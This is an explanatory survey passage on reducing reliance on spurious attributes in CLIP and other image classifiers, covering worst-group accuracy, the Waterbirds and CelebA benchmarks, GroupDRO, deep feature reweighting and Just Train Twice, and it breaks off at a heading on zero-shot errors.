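# Reducing reliance on unknown spurious attributes in CLIP and other contrastively trained models: adapters, recalibration and concept-based correction

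## Spurious attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious attribute is a feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but does not determine it. Photographs of gulls usually show water, so a classifier that detects water will label most of them correctly but mislabel a gull in a field. The bird's shape is a core feature because it determines the class wherever the bird is. Classifiers learn to rely on spurious attributes because doing so works for most training images, and the errors fall on the few images where the correlation does not hold.

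The problem extends to CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a family of OpenAI models that match images with text and that developers adapt to many classification tasks. Older remedies often require a person to label the spurious attribute in every training image, or retrain the whole network. Both are expensive, and people can't label an attribute they haven't noticed. More recent methods try to correct CLIP without these labels, either by training a small component or by adjusting the model's outputs.

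### How CLIP learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of up to about a thousand numbers. The last layer of the image encoder, the projection head, maps image features into a space shared with text, and the text encoder ends in a similar layer. CLIP then scales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity.

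Training proceeds in batches. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$. The score of each possible pairing is $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where the temperature $\tau$ is a number that the model also learns and that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

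The first term is small when image $i$ is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption $i$ is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. Minimising the sum makes the $N$ true pairs more similar and the $N^2 - N$ false pairings less similar. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

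This loss does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. If captions that mention gulls tend to accompany pictures of the sea, an image embedding that encodes the sea makes the right caption easier to identify, which lowers the loss.

After training, CLIP can classify images for a task on which nobody has trained it. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in, and the text encoder turns it into a class embedding $w_c$. The prediction for an image with embedding $u$ is the class whose embedding is most similar:

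$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; w_c \cdot u.$$

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy somewhat. Captions on the internet are rarely a single word, and a class name alone can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine). Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by using the sentence instead of the class name. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

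The formula above is that of a linear classifier whose weights come from text. A linear probe has the same form, but its weights come from training on labelled images while CLIP's encoders stay frozen. An adapter leaves the class embeddings in place and transforms the image embedding before the comparison. The version in Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, is a network with two layers,

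$$A(u) = W_2^{\top}\max(0,\, W_1^{\top}u),$$

which squeezes the embedding down to (usually) 128 numbers and expands it again. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder this adds 263,424 trainable parameters, about 1% of the 25.6 million in a full ResNet-50. Because the encoders do not change, a developer computes the embedding of each training image once and never runs the large model again during training.

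Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional networks and three vision transformers as image encoders. Most robustness papers report results for the smallest convolutional network, ResNet-50, and the largest vision transformer, ViT-L/14.

### Groups and the two accuracies

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its class and $a$ the value of its spurious attribute. A group $g = (y, a)$ contains all examples with class $y$ and attribute value $a$. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to. A minority group is one that is rare in training because its examples do not follow the correlation between $y$ and $a$.

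For a classifier $f$, the accuracy on one group is the probability of a correct answer within it, and the two figures that papers report follow from that:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f) = P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f), \qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f).$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data, and WGA is worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over all training examples. That mean also weights each group by its size, so a group with one per cent of the images has little influence on what the classifier learns.

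Reliance on a spurious attribute usually produces a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The gap does not prove such reliance, since a model may also do badly on a group whose images are hard or too few to learn from.

### Waterbirds, worked through

The most common test of this kind uses artificial images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

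The training set has 4,795 images. Of these, 1,057 show waterbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. The remaining 3,682 show landbirds, with about 184 of them on water given the 95/5 split.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%. Its accuracy is 100% on two groups and zero on the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A real network that detects backgrounds imperfectly would score slightly above zero on the minority groups by accident. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so getting all of them wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

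In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues instead placed half of each class on each background, because the minority groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The background classifier would therefore get 50% of the test images right. To report an average that reflects the training distribution, they weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which restores the 95%. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead describes its average as one over the classes of the test set. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on such weights.

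A real network can come close to the idealised background classifier. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 (not CLIP) by ERM for one pass over the data, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. By then the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the remaining gap came from a failure to generalise from the rare examples to new ones.

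### The other recurring tests

Papers on the subject draw on a small stock of further datasets.

| Test | Task | What divides a class into groups |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | Gender |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor background |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without a finding | Race and gender of the patient |
| Living-17 | Broad kinds of animal | Finer kinds, such as gibbon and gorilla among apes |
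| BAR | Six human actions | Place of the action |
| ISIC | Malignant or benign skin lesion | Features of the photograph outside the lesion |

CelebA contains portraits of celebrities and is much larger than Waterbirds, with 162,770 training images. Its correlation between hair color and gender occurs naturally, and over 94% of the blond people are women. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images. MetaShift also consists of natural photographs, with cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

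CheXpert, a dataset of over 200,000 X-rays from Stanford's medical centre, differs in that its attributes describe the patient. You et al. combine three race categories, two gender categories and the two classes into twelve groups. Poor worst-group accuracy here means the classifier is less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, and the cause may be harder to see in the image than a lake behind a bird.

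Living-17 fits the definition of a spurious attribute only loosely, because its groups are subclasses. A gibbon's own core features make it an ape, and there is no misleading background. The original benchmark uses some subclasses for training and others for testing. Zhang and Ré moved 5% of the images of each test subclass into the training data so that every group occurs in training.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, made the same kind of change to BAR. Its training images show six actions in characteristic places, such as climbing on rock walls, diving underwater and vaulting against the sky, while its test images show the same actions in other places. The paper reports only worst-group accuracy for BAR because the majority groups never appear in the test set. ISIC takes its name from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, an archive of photographs of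 skin lesions. Coloured patches, rulers or hairs in the photographs can correlate with a diagnosis even though they are irrelevant to it.

### GroupDRO, the reference with labels

If every training image carries a group label, the definition of worst-group accuracy suggests its own remedy. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the mean loss of ERM with the mean loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. With $\ell$ for the loss, $\theta$ for the parameters of the classifier and $\hat{P}_g$ for the training examples of group $g$, the two objectives are

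$$\text{ERM:}\;\; \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{GroupDRO:}\;\; \min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and scales each example's update to the classifier by the weight of its group. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The classifier takes only the image as input, so no group labels are needed at test time.

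The GroupDRO objective alone was not enough. A large network can drive its loss to almost zero on every training image, including those in the worst group, which leaves GroupDRO nothing to correct. On CelebA, networks trained to that point scored 41.1% on the worst group under either objective. The remedy was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a strong penalty on large weights, GroupDRO reached 86.7% on the worst group and ERM 37.8%. In a wider search over settings, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% for ERM, and 88.9% on CelebA, against 47.8%. Its average accuracy was lower by 3.5 and 2.0 points respectively.

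Sagawa and colleagues also tested imperfect group labels on CelebA. They withheld the gender label and supplied a related one, whether the person wears lipstick, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups still reached 78.9%. Approximate groups can therefore provide much of the benefit of exact ones, which is encouraging for methods that have to guess the groups.

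You et al. applied GroupDRO to CLIP, training only the projection head, and obtained worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 75.1% with the ResNet-50 encoder and 90.8% with a ViT-L/14. Papers on label-free methods usually report such figures for comparison, but they are not an upper limit. In the comparison by Zhu et al., some methods that don't use group labels for the training data score above GroupDRO with the ResNet-50 encoder.

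### Three meanings of "without annotations"

Authors describe their methods as working without group annotations in three quite different situations.

The attribute may be known but unlabelled, as when a developer suspects that backgrounds mislead the classifier but nobody has labelled them. With CLIP, the developer can still use this knowledge, because the text encoder accepts a description of the attribute. The developer can write prompts that name the groups ("a waterbird on a land background"), have CLIP label the backgrounds by zero-shot classification, or look for the direction in embedding space that corresponds to the background and remove it. These methods are not guaranteed to work. In Zhang and Ré's tests with the ResNet-50 encoder, prompts that named the groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues found that it dropped on both.

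More often, the training algorithm receives no information about the attribute, but the validation set, which is held-out data for choosing between versions of a model, has group labels. Researchers use these labels to choose the learning rate, stopping point and other settings by worst-group accuracy. Zhang and Ré state this assumption explicitly and also use the labels to choose the wording of prompts. You et al. present their method as needing no group annotations, but they also keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which can't be computed without group labels. "Unknown" here means only that the training algorithm isn't given the attribute, since somebody has already identified it and recorded it for the validation images. Zhang and Ré acknowledge this when they reason that researchers can tell from validation labels which groups the test data could contain,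 and so include prompts that name the groups among their baselines.

Such selection is easier on Waterbirds than it would normally be, because the validation set, like the test set, has equal numbers of images on each background within a class. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a validation set as skewed as the training data would be harder and noisier.

In the strictest case, the developer has only images and class labels, and does not know at any stage what might mislead the classifier. The developer can still infer pseudo-groups, which stand in for the missing group labels, from a model's mistakes or from clusters among its embeddings. A search over many nameable properties may also turn up a suspicious one for a person to examine. However, the developer cannot check progress by worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy is a poor substitute, since it would have favoured ERM over GroupDRO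 in both of the comparisons above. The settings therefore have to come from theory, experience on other datasets or a fixed rule.

The BAR experiment of Zhu and colleagues comes closest to these conditions. The dataset has no validation set, and they evaluated the model after the final training epoch. They could still measure the result because the benchmark's test images have known groups. A developer with an unexamined dataset could not make that measurement.

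## What CLIP's embeddings contain and how ordinary training misuses it

The contrastive loss rewards an image encoder for recording whatever helps match an image to its caption, including the water behind a heron. The water helps even if the caption is just "heron", because that caption is more likely to belong to a picture with water in it than to a picture of a car park.

### Context as evidence

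A standard result about contrastive losses indicates how much weight the context receives. Let $p(x,t)$ be the probability that image $x$ and caption $t$ occur as a pair, and $p(x)$ and $p(t)$ their separate probabilities. If the encoders were flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, the score of a pairing would be

$$s(x,t)=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}.$$

The score is high when an image and a caption occur together more often than they would by chance. Now let captions $t_1$ and $t_2$ name two classes, waterbird and landbird. Suppose an image consists of a bird $b$ and a background $a$, and that within a class the background is independent of the bird's appearance. The zero-shot prediction then depends on the sign of

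$$s(x,t_1)-s(x,t_2)=\log\frac{p(b\mid t_1)}{p(b\mid t_2)}+\log\frac{p(a\mid t_1)}{p(a\mid t_2)}.$$

The first term is the evidence from the bird and the second is the evidence from the background. If water is ten times as common with waterbird captions as with landbird captions, CLIP will misclassify a landbird on water unless the bird's appearance favours "landbird" by more than ten to one. A sharp picture of a distinctive species would easily do so, but a small or partly hidden bird might not.

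Real encoders only approximate this optimum, and the independence assumption is a simplification. But the additive form has some empirical support outside CLIP. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that an ordinary classifier's outputs on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

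The formula gives captions no advantage over class labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, also conclude from their own theoretical analysis that CLIP's objective offers no additional robustness over ordinary supervised training. Their results from fine-tuning CLIP models on data with synthetic spurious features were consistent with this conclusion.

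The loss can also leave the object poorly learned. For a true pair, the gradient that raises its score is proportional to $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption. Once the background alone brings $q$ close to one, training on that pair does little to improve the encoding of the bird. Large batches should reduce this effect, because many of the 32,768 captions in a CLIP batch may suit the same background, and the model then needs finer details to tell them apart.

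Similar reasoning applies to contrastive models that learn from images alone. SimCLR, which Google researchers published in 2020, takes two random crops of one photograph and distorts their colours. It then trains a network to give them similar embeddings and to separate them from crops of other photographs. If the photograph shows a heron at a lake, both crops are likely to include some of the lake, so encoding the lake helps to match them, and no caption singles out the bird. The choice of distortions matters because a feature that they alter at random is useless for matching. We can predict from this that such models store context, but not what their worst-group accuracy will be. Kirichenko and colleagues mention self-supervised training, which includes SimCLR, only as a possible future source of better features.

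### How context affects zero-shot decisions

You et al. plotted CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds images in two dimensions. The images separated much more clearly by background than by kind of bird. They also used GradCAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a model's output. In the last layer of the ResNet-50 encoder, the highlighted region was small and often lay in the background. However, two-dimensional plots show only the strongest patterns in an embedding, so the embeddings could still contain information about the bird that the plots don't show.

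Similar failures occur with other objects. When CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs in *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), its accuracy on spiders against a beach was about 42%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), a search over ImageNet classes found a correlation between pacifiers and babies' faces, and CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers dropped by 69.1% in pictures without a baby.

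CLIP doesn't always rely on spurious attributes more than other models do. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports that adding random noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle photographs reduced accuracy by 53.8 percentage points for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder, 73.8 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 30.8 points for an ordinary ViT-B/32 classifier.

Zhang and Ré made the broadest measurement, covering eleven pretrained models and nine benchmarks. Seven of the models were versions of CLIP, two were versions of CLOOB (a related vision-language model) and two were GPT-Neo language models, which they used for the two text benchmarks. They found noticeable gaps between average and worst-group accuracy on every benchmark except FMoW (satellite images) and Amazon (product reviews). The table gives their results for four image benchmarks, as worst-group accuracy followed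 by average accuracy, in per cent. CIFAR-10.02 contains images of ten kinds of object from two source datasets, which define the groups.

| Encoder and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 39.1 / 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 51.3 / 77.7 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 86.0 |
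| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 72.0 / 93.2 |
| ViT-L/14, linear probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 87.5 / 96.1 |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 | 82.7 / 98.2 | 87.0 / 96.9 |

Zhang and Ré attribute the 6.0% to CelebA in their introduction, but their tables list it under Living-17, where it also matches the stated gap of 80.7 points.

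Zhang and Ré chose the prompt template with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so careless prompting doesn't explain the zero-shot figures. The figures do depend on the set-up, and *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a much smaller gap for CLIP, with 88.3% on waterbirds over water and 70.1% on waterbirds over land. A larger encoder doesn't reliably help, since ViT-L/14 does worse than ResNet-50 on the worst group of Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17.

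### Why ordinary training can make it worse

On CelebA, training a linear probe on the ResNet-50 embeddings raises average accuracy by 12.8 points but lowers worst-group accuracy by 62.1 points. The adapter lowers worst-group accuracy by 37.9 points. Both methods would look successful if only average accuracy were measured.

Unequal group sizes can cause this. In the Waterbirds training set, 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds appear on land. A classifier that fits these frequencies starts from odds of 62 to one against "waterbird" whenever it detects a land background, and the bird's own features have to outweigh those odds. On a water background, the odds against "landbird" are only 5.7 to one. In CelebA, men with other hair colors outnumber blond men by about 48 to one. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, so errors on them barely lower average accuracy.

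The zero-shot classifier isn't trained on CelebA, so the rarity of blond men in that dataset doesn't affect it. Its errors come from correlations in the web captions. They are spread more evenly across the groups, but there are many of them. Its average accuracy of 81.9% is lower than the roughly 85% that a classifier would get on the training images by always answering "not blond".

Ordinary training improves the worst group on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02 with both encoders. Zhang and Ré classify the Living-17 training data as balanced. The groups in CIFAR-10.02 are very unequal, ranging from 431 to 4,039 images, so imbalance alone does not make ordinary training harm the worst group. The likely reason is that both sources in CIFAR-10.02 supply images of all ten classes, and an image's source is of little use in predicting its class. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the attribute helps predict the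 class, so a model can lower its training loss by using it.

The effect of a linear probe also depends on the encoder. On Waterbirds, it lowers worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 (from 36.6% to 7.9%) but raises it with ViT-L/14 (from 25.7% to 65.9%). One explanation is that the larger encoder represents the birds more distinctly, so their features can outweigh the evidence from the background. On CelebA, however, the probe lowers worst-group accuracy with both encoders.

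Tests on ImageNet support the same conclusion. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that training a linear classifier on a fixed CLIP encoder with ImageNet labels significantly reduced effective robustness, which is accuracy on unusual images relative to what ordinary accuracy would predict. *From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP without further training to linear classifiers across several vision transformers. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations but significantly worse on ambiguous class names and images that contain text.

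### Deep feature reweighting

These failures may occur either because the embeddings contain too little information about the core feature or because the classifier gives that information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues devised a test that distinguishes these two explanations, and a remedy that follows from the test.

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds, with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the test images' backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. A network trained without any minority examples scored 38.4% on the normal test images and 94% on the grey ones. Both grey-background scores were close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions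 when the two conflicted. ImageNet contains many birds, so pretraining may explain much of this ability to recognise them.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) acts on this finding:

1. Train the network on all the training data by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Assemble a small "reweighting" set in which all groups are equally large. Kirichenko and colleagues take it from the validation data, keeping the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group.
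4. Train a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with an $\ell_1$ penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random samples and average the weights. In the balanced set, water is equally common in both classes, so the background term in the formula above is $\log 1 = 0$. The background no longer helps predict the class, so logistic regression has to rely on the bird.

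On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. These results are comparable to GroupDRO's, which needs group labels for the whole training set and retrains the whole network.

You et al. repeated the test on CLIP. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Their baselines differ from Zhang and Ré's, so the useful comparison is between the two methods within the same encoder.

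| | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, DFR | ViT-L/14, ERM | ViT-L/14, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.6 | 73.2 | 57.9 | 89.7 |
| CelebA | 52.8 | 82.2 | 23.3 | 85.6 |
| CheXpert | 18.5 | 60.6 | 14.1 | 68.1 |
| MetaShift | 73.9 | 83.1 | 89.2 | 92.3 |

Retraining the last layer cannot add information to the frozen features beneath it, so CLIP's features must already have contained enough to classify most members of the minority groups. On these benchmarks, much of the problem comes from how the last layer combines the features. On Waterbirds, the correction lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 83.8% with ResNet-50 but raised it slightly, from 97.6% to 97.8%, with the vision transformer. This suggests that the vision transformer represents bird and background so that a linear layer can separate them more cleanly.

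DFR needs group labels for the reweighting set, so it doesn't solve the problem of an unknown attribute. Zhang and Ré tried it with guessed groups, treating the examples that zero-shot CLIP got right and wrong as two groups. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 65.9% when they enlarged the smaller guessed group, the same as with a plain linear probe, and 51.9% when they cut down the larger one. On CelebA, both versions greatly improved on the linear probe. How much reweighting helps therefore depends on how well the guessed groups match the real ones.

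### What a frozen embedding may lack

If two images have the same embedding, any classifier or adapter that takes only this embedding as input must produce the same output for both. Zhang and Ré acknowledge that this limits how well their own approach can perform, and they expect it to matter most when the task differs greatly from the pretraining data. The chest X-rays in CheXpert may be such a case. Even with correct group labels, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of only 60.6% and 68.1% there, though this could also be because the images are hard to classify or their labels are unreliable.

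Kirichenko and colleagues tested the limits of last-layer retraining on artificial images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious attribute, and the bottom half showed the object that determined the class. When the digit predicted the class perfectly in training, a small network scored zero on the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the core feature when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing. This worked much less well when it showed a car or a truck, which are far harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. When the correlation was 99% instead of perfect, the network learned to distinguish cars from trucks well. A few counterexamples in training can therefore determine whether the network learns a core feature that a new last layer can recover.

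Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A developer who receives only CLIP's final embeddings cannot use this method.

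### Natural photographs

Waterbirds consists of pasted images, and researchers chose its correlation. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on ordinary photographs. They collected animal pictures from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public LAION-400M dataset, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

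The table shows zero-shot accuracy for five of the CLIP models they tested, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
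| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

The first row overstates the problem because that model's own errors defined the groups. The drop also appears in models that weren't used to select the groups, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and carefully filtered data such as DataComp reduce the reliance on backgrounds, while more data alone does not. That conclusion depends partly on measuring the drop in percentage points, because the error rate roughly doubles from easy to hard in all five rows.

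Wang and colleagues also found smaller drops in classifiers trained on ImageNet, but they selected the test data to target CLIP's weaknesses, so this doesn't show that such classifiers are more robust in general. Earlier comparisons had the opposite bias because their test sets targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

A more basic objection is that the easy and hard photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined which parts of an image CLIP used when it made a mistake. The method divides an image into clusters of similar patches, blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time, and records how far the similarity to the predicted class falls. An error counts as background-driven if the important regions lie mainly outside the animal.

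With a ViT-B/16 encoder, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. These errors affected about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group, so they explain roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two error rates. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues also point to differences in pose, viewpoint and the animal's size in the picture.

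This analysis probably underestimates the role of backgrounds because it measures which regions support the predicted class, while the decision depends on the difference between two classes. A spotted coat supports "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally, so the surrounding grass may decide between them. If the grass leads to the wrong choice, the analysis would still attribute the mistake to the animal.

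Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark, COVAR, changes one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, which gave 33,000 images. Further changes to scale, viewpoint, orientation, position and cropping brought the total to 396,000. Changing the background alone lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 encoder by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the image editing could account for part of the loss.

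Across 18 CLIP variants and related models, changes of scale and viewpoint caused the largest further losses in accuracy. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 56.5% on the images with new backgrounds to 28.3% when the scale changed too, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 17.1% to 30.1%. A change of viewpoint lowered accuracy to 26.7%, but that share barely changed, at 16.7%. Viewpoint thus seems to be a separate weakness, while a change of scale also makes CLIP more dependent on the background. This fits the additive formula if rescaling weakens the evidence from the object but not the evidence from the background.

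In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and classified the result without further training. Accuracy improved on all their benchmarks, including CounterAnimal, and came close to 100% on Waterbirds. One of their two ways of choosing which object to classify uses the true label, so its results show what is possible with a perfect choice rather than what a deployed system would achieve. The procedure also crops the image and enlarges the object, so the change of scale may explain part of the improvement.

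## Inferring hidden groups from mistakes and clusters

Retraining the last layer corrects much of CLIP's reliance on backgrounds when group labels are available. Without them, most methods estimate which training examples break the spurious correlation and use the estimates in place of labels. Usually each example of class $y$ gets a flag $\hat a$, which is 1 if the example seems to break the correlation and 0 otherwise. The pair $\hat g = (y, \hat a)$ is the example's pseudo-group.

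A biased classifier can supply the flags, because it tends to be wrong where the correlation fails. The idealised background classifier for Waterbirds makes 240 training errors, which are exactly the two minority groups (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). Real classifiers also make errors for other reasons, so recall and precision are used to measure the quality of the flags. Recall is the share of a minority group that is flagged, and precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to that group. Flagging Waterbirds images at random would give a precision of 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

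### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple method of this kind, known as JTT:

1. Train an identification model $\hat f$ by ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes over the data).
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set, $E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f(x_i) \neq y_i\}$.
3. Train a second model on all the data, giving the examples in $E$ a larger weight $\lambda$:

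$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The second model trains on each flagged example $\lambda$ times per epoch and on every other example once. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary ERM.

Training of the identification model has to stop early because a large network eventually classifies every training image correctly, which leaves $E$ empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when this model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and dropped outside that range.

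JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. These results come from ordinary image classifiers trained in full, not from CLIP.

The Waterbirds error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Its precision was 19.1%, so it had about 257 images in total. The over-representation figures that Liu and colleagues report for each group imply that about 53% of the set was waterbirds on water, 27% landbirds on water, 19% waterbirds on land and less than 2% landbirds on land. More than half of the flagged images therefore followed the correlation, probably because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the network also makes more errors on that class.

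These apparent mistakes were useful. Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, but it barely changed, at 86.0%, when they instead replaced every flagged image with a random one from the same group. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of groups and classes, and which images represent them seems to matter little.

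Choosing the settings is harder. Liu and colleagues used the group labels of the validation set to select the stopping point and $\lambda$. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are worse than those of an ERM model tuned with group labels. On Waterbirds, group labels for a tenth of the validation set (119 images) were enough for JTT to reach 86.9%, but with a twentieth it reached only 76.0%.

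Learning from Failure, a slightly older method, deliberately makes its first model biased. The model's loss is $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times that of the usual cross-entropy, so training concentrates on examples where $p$ is already high. A second model trains at the same time, with more weight on examples where the biased model's loss is much higher than its own. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Learning from Failure reached worst-group accuracies of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, both lower than JTT's.

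### Zero-shot errors

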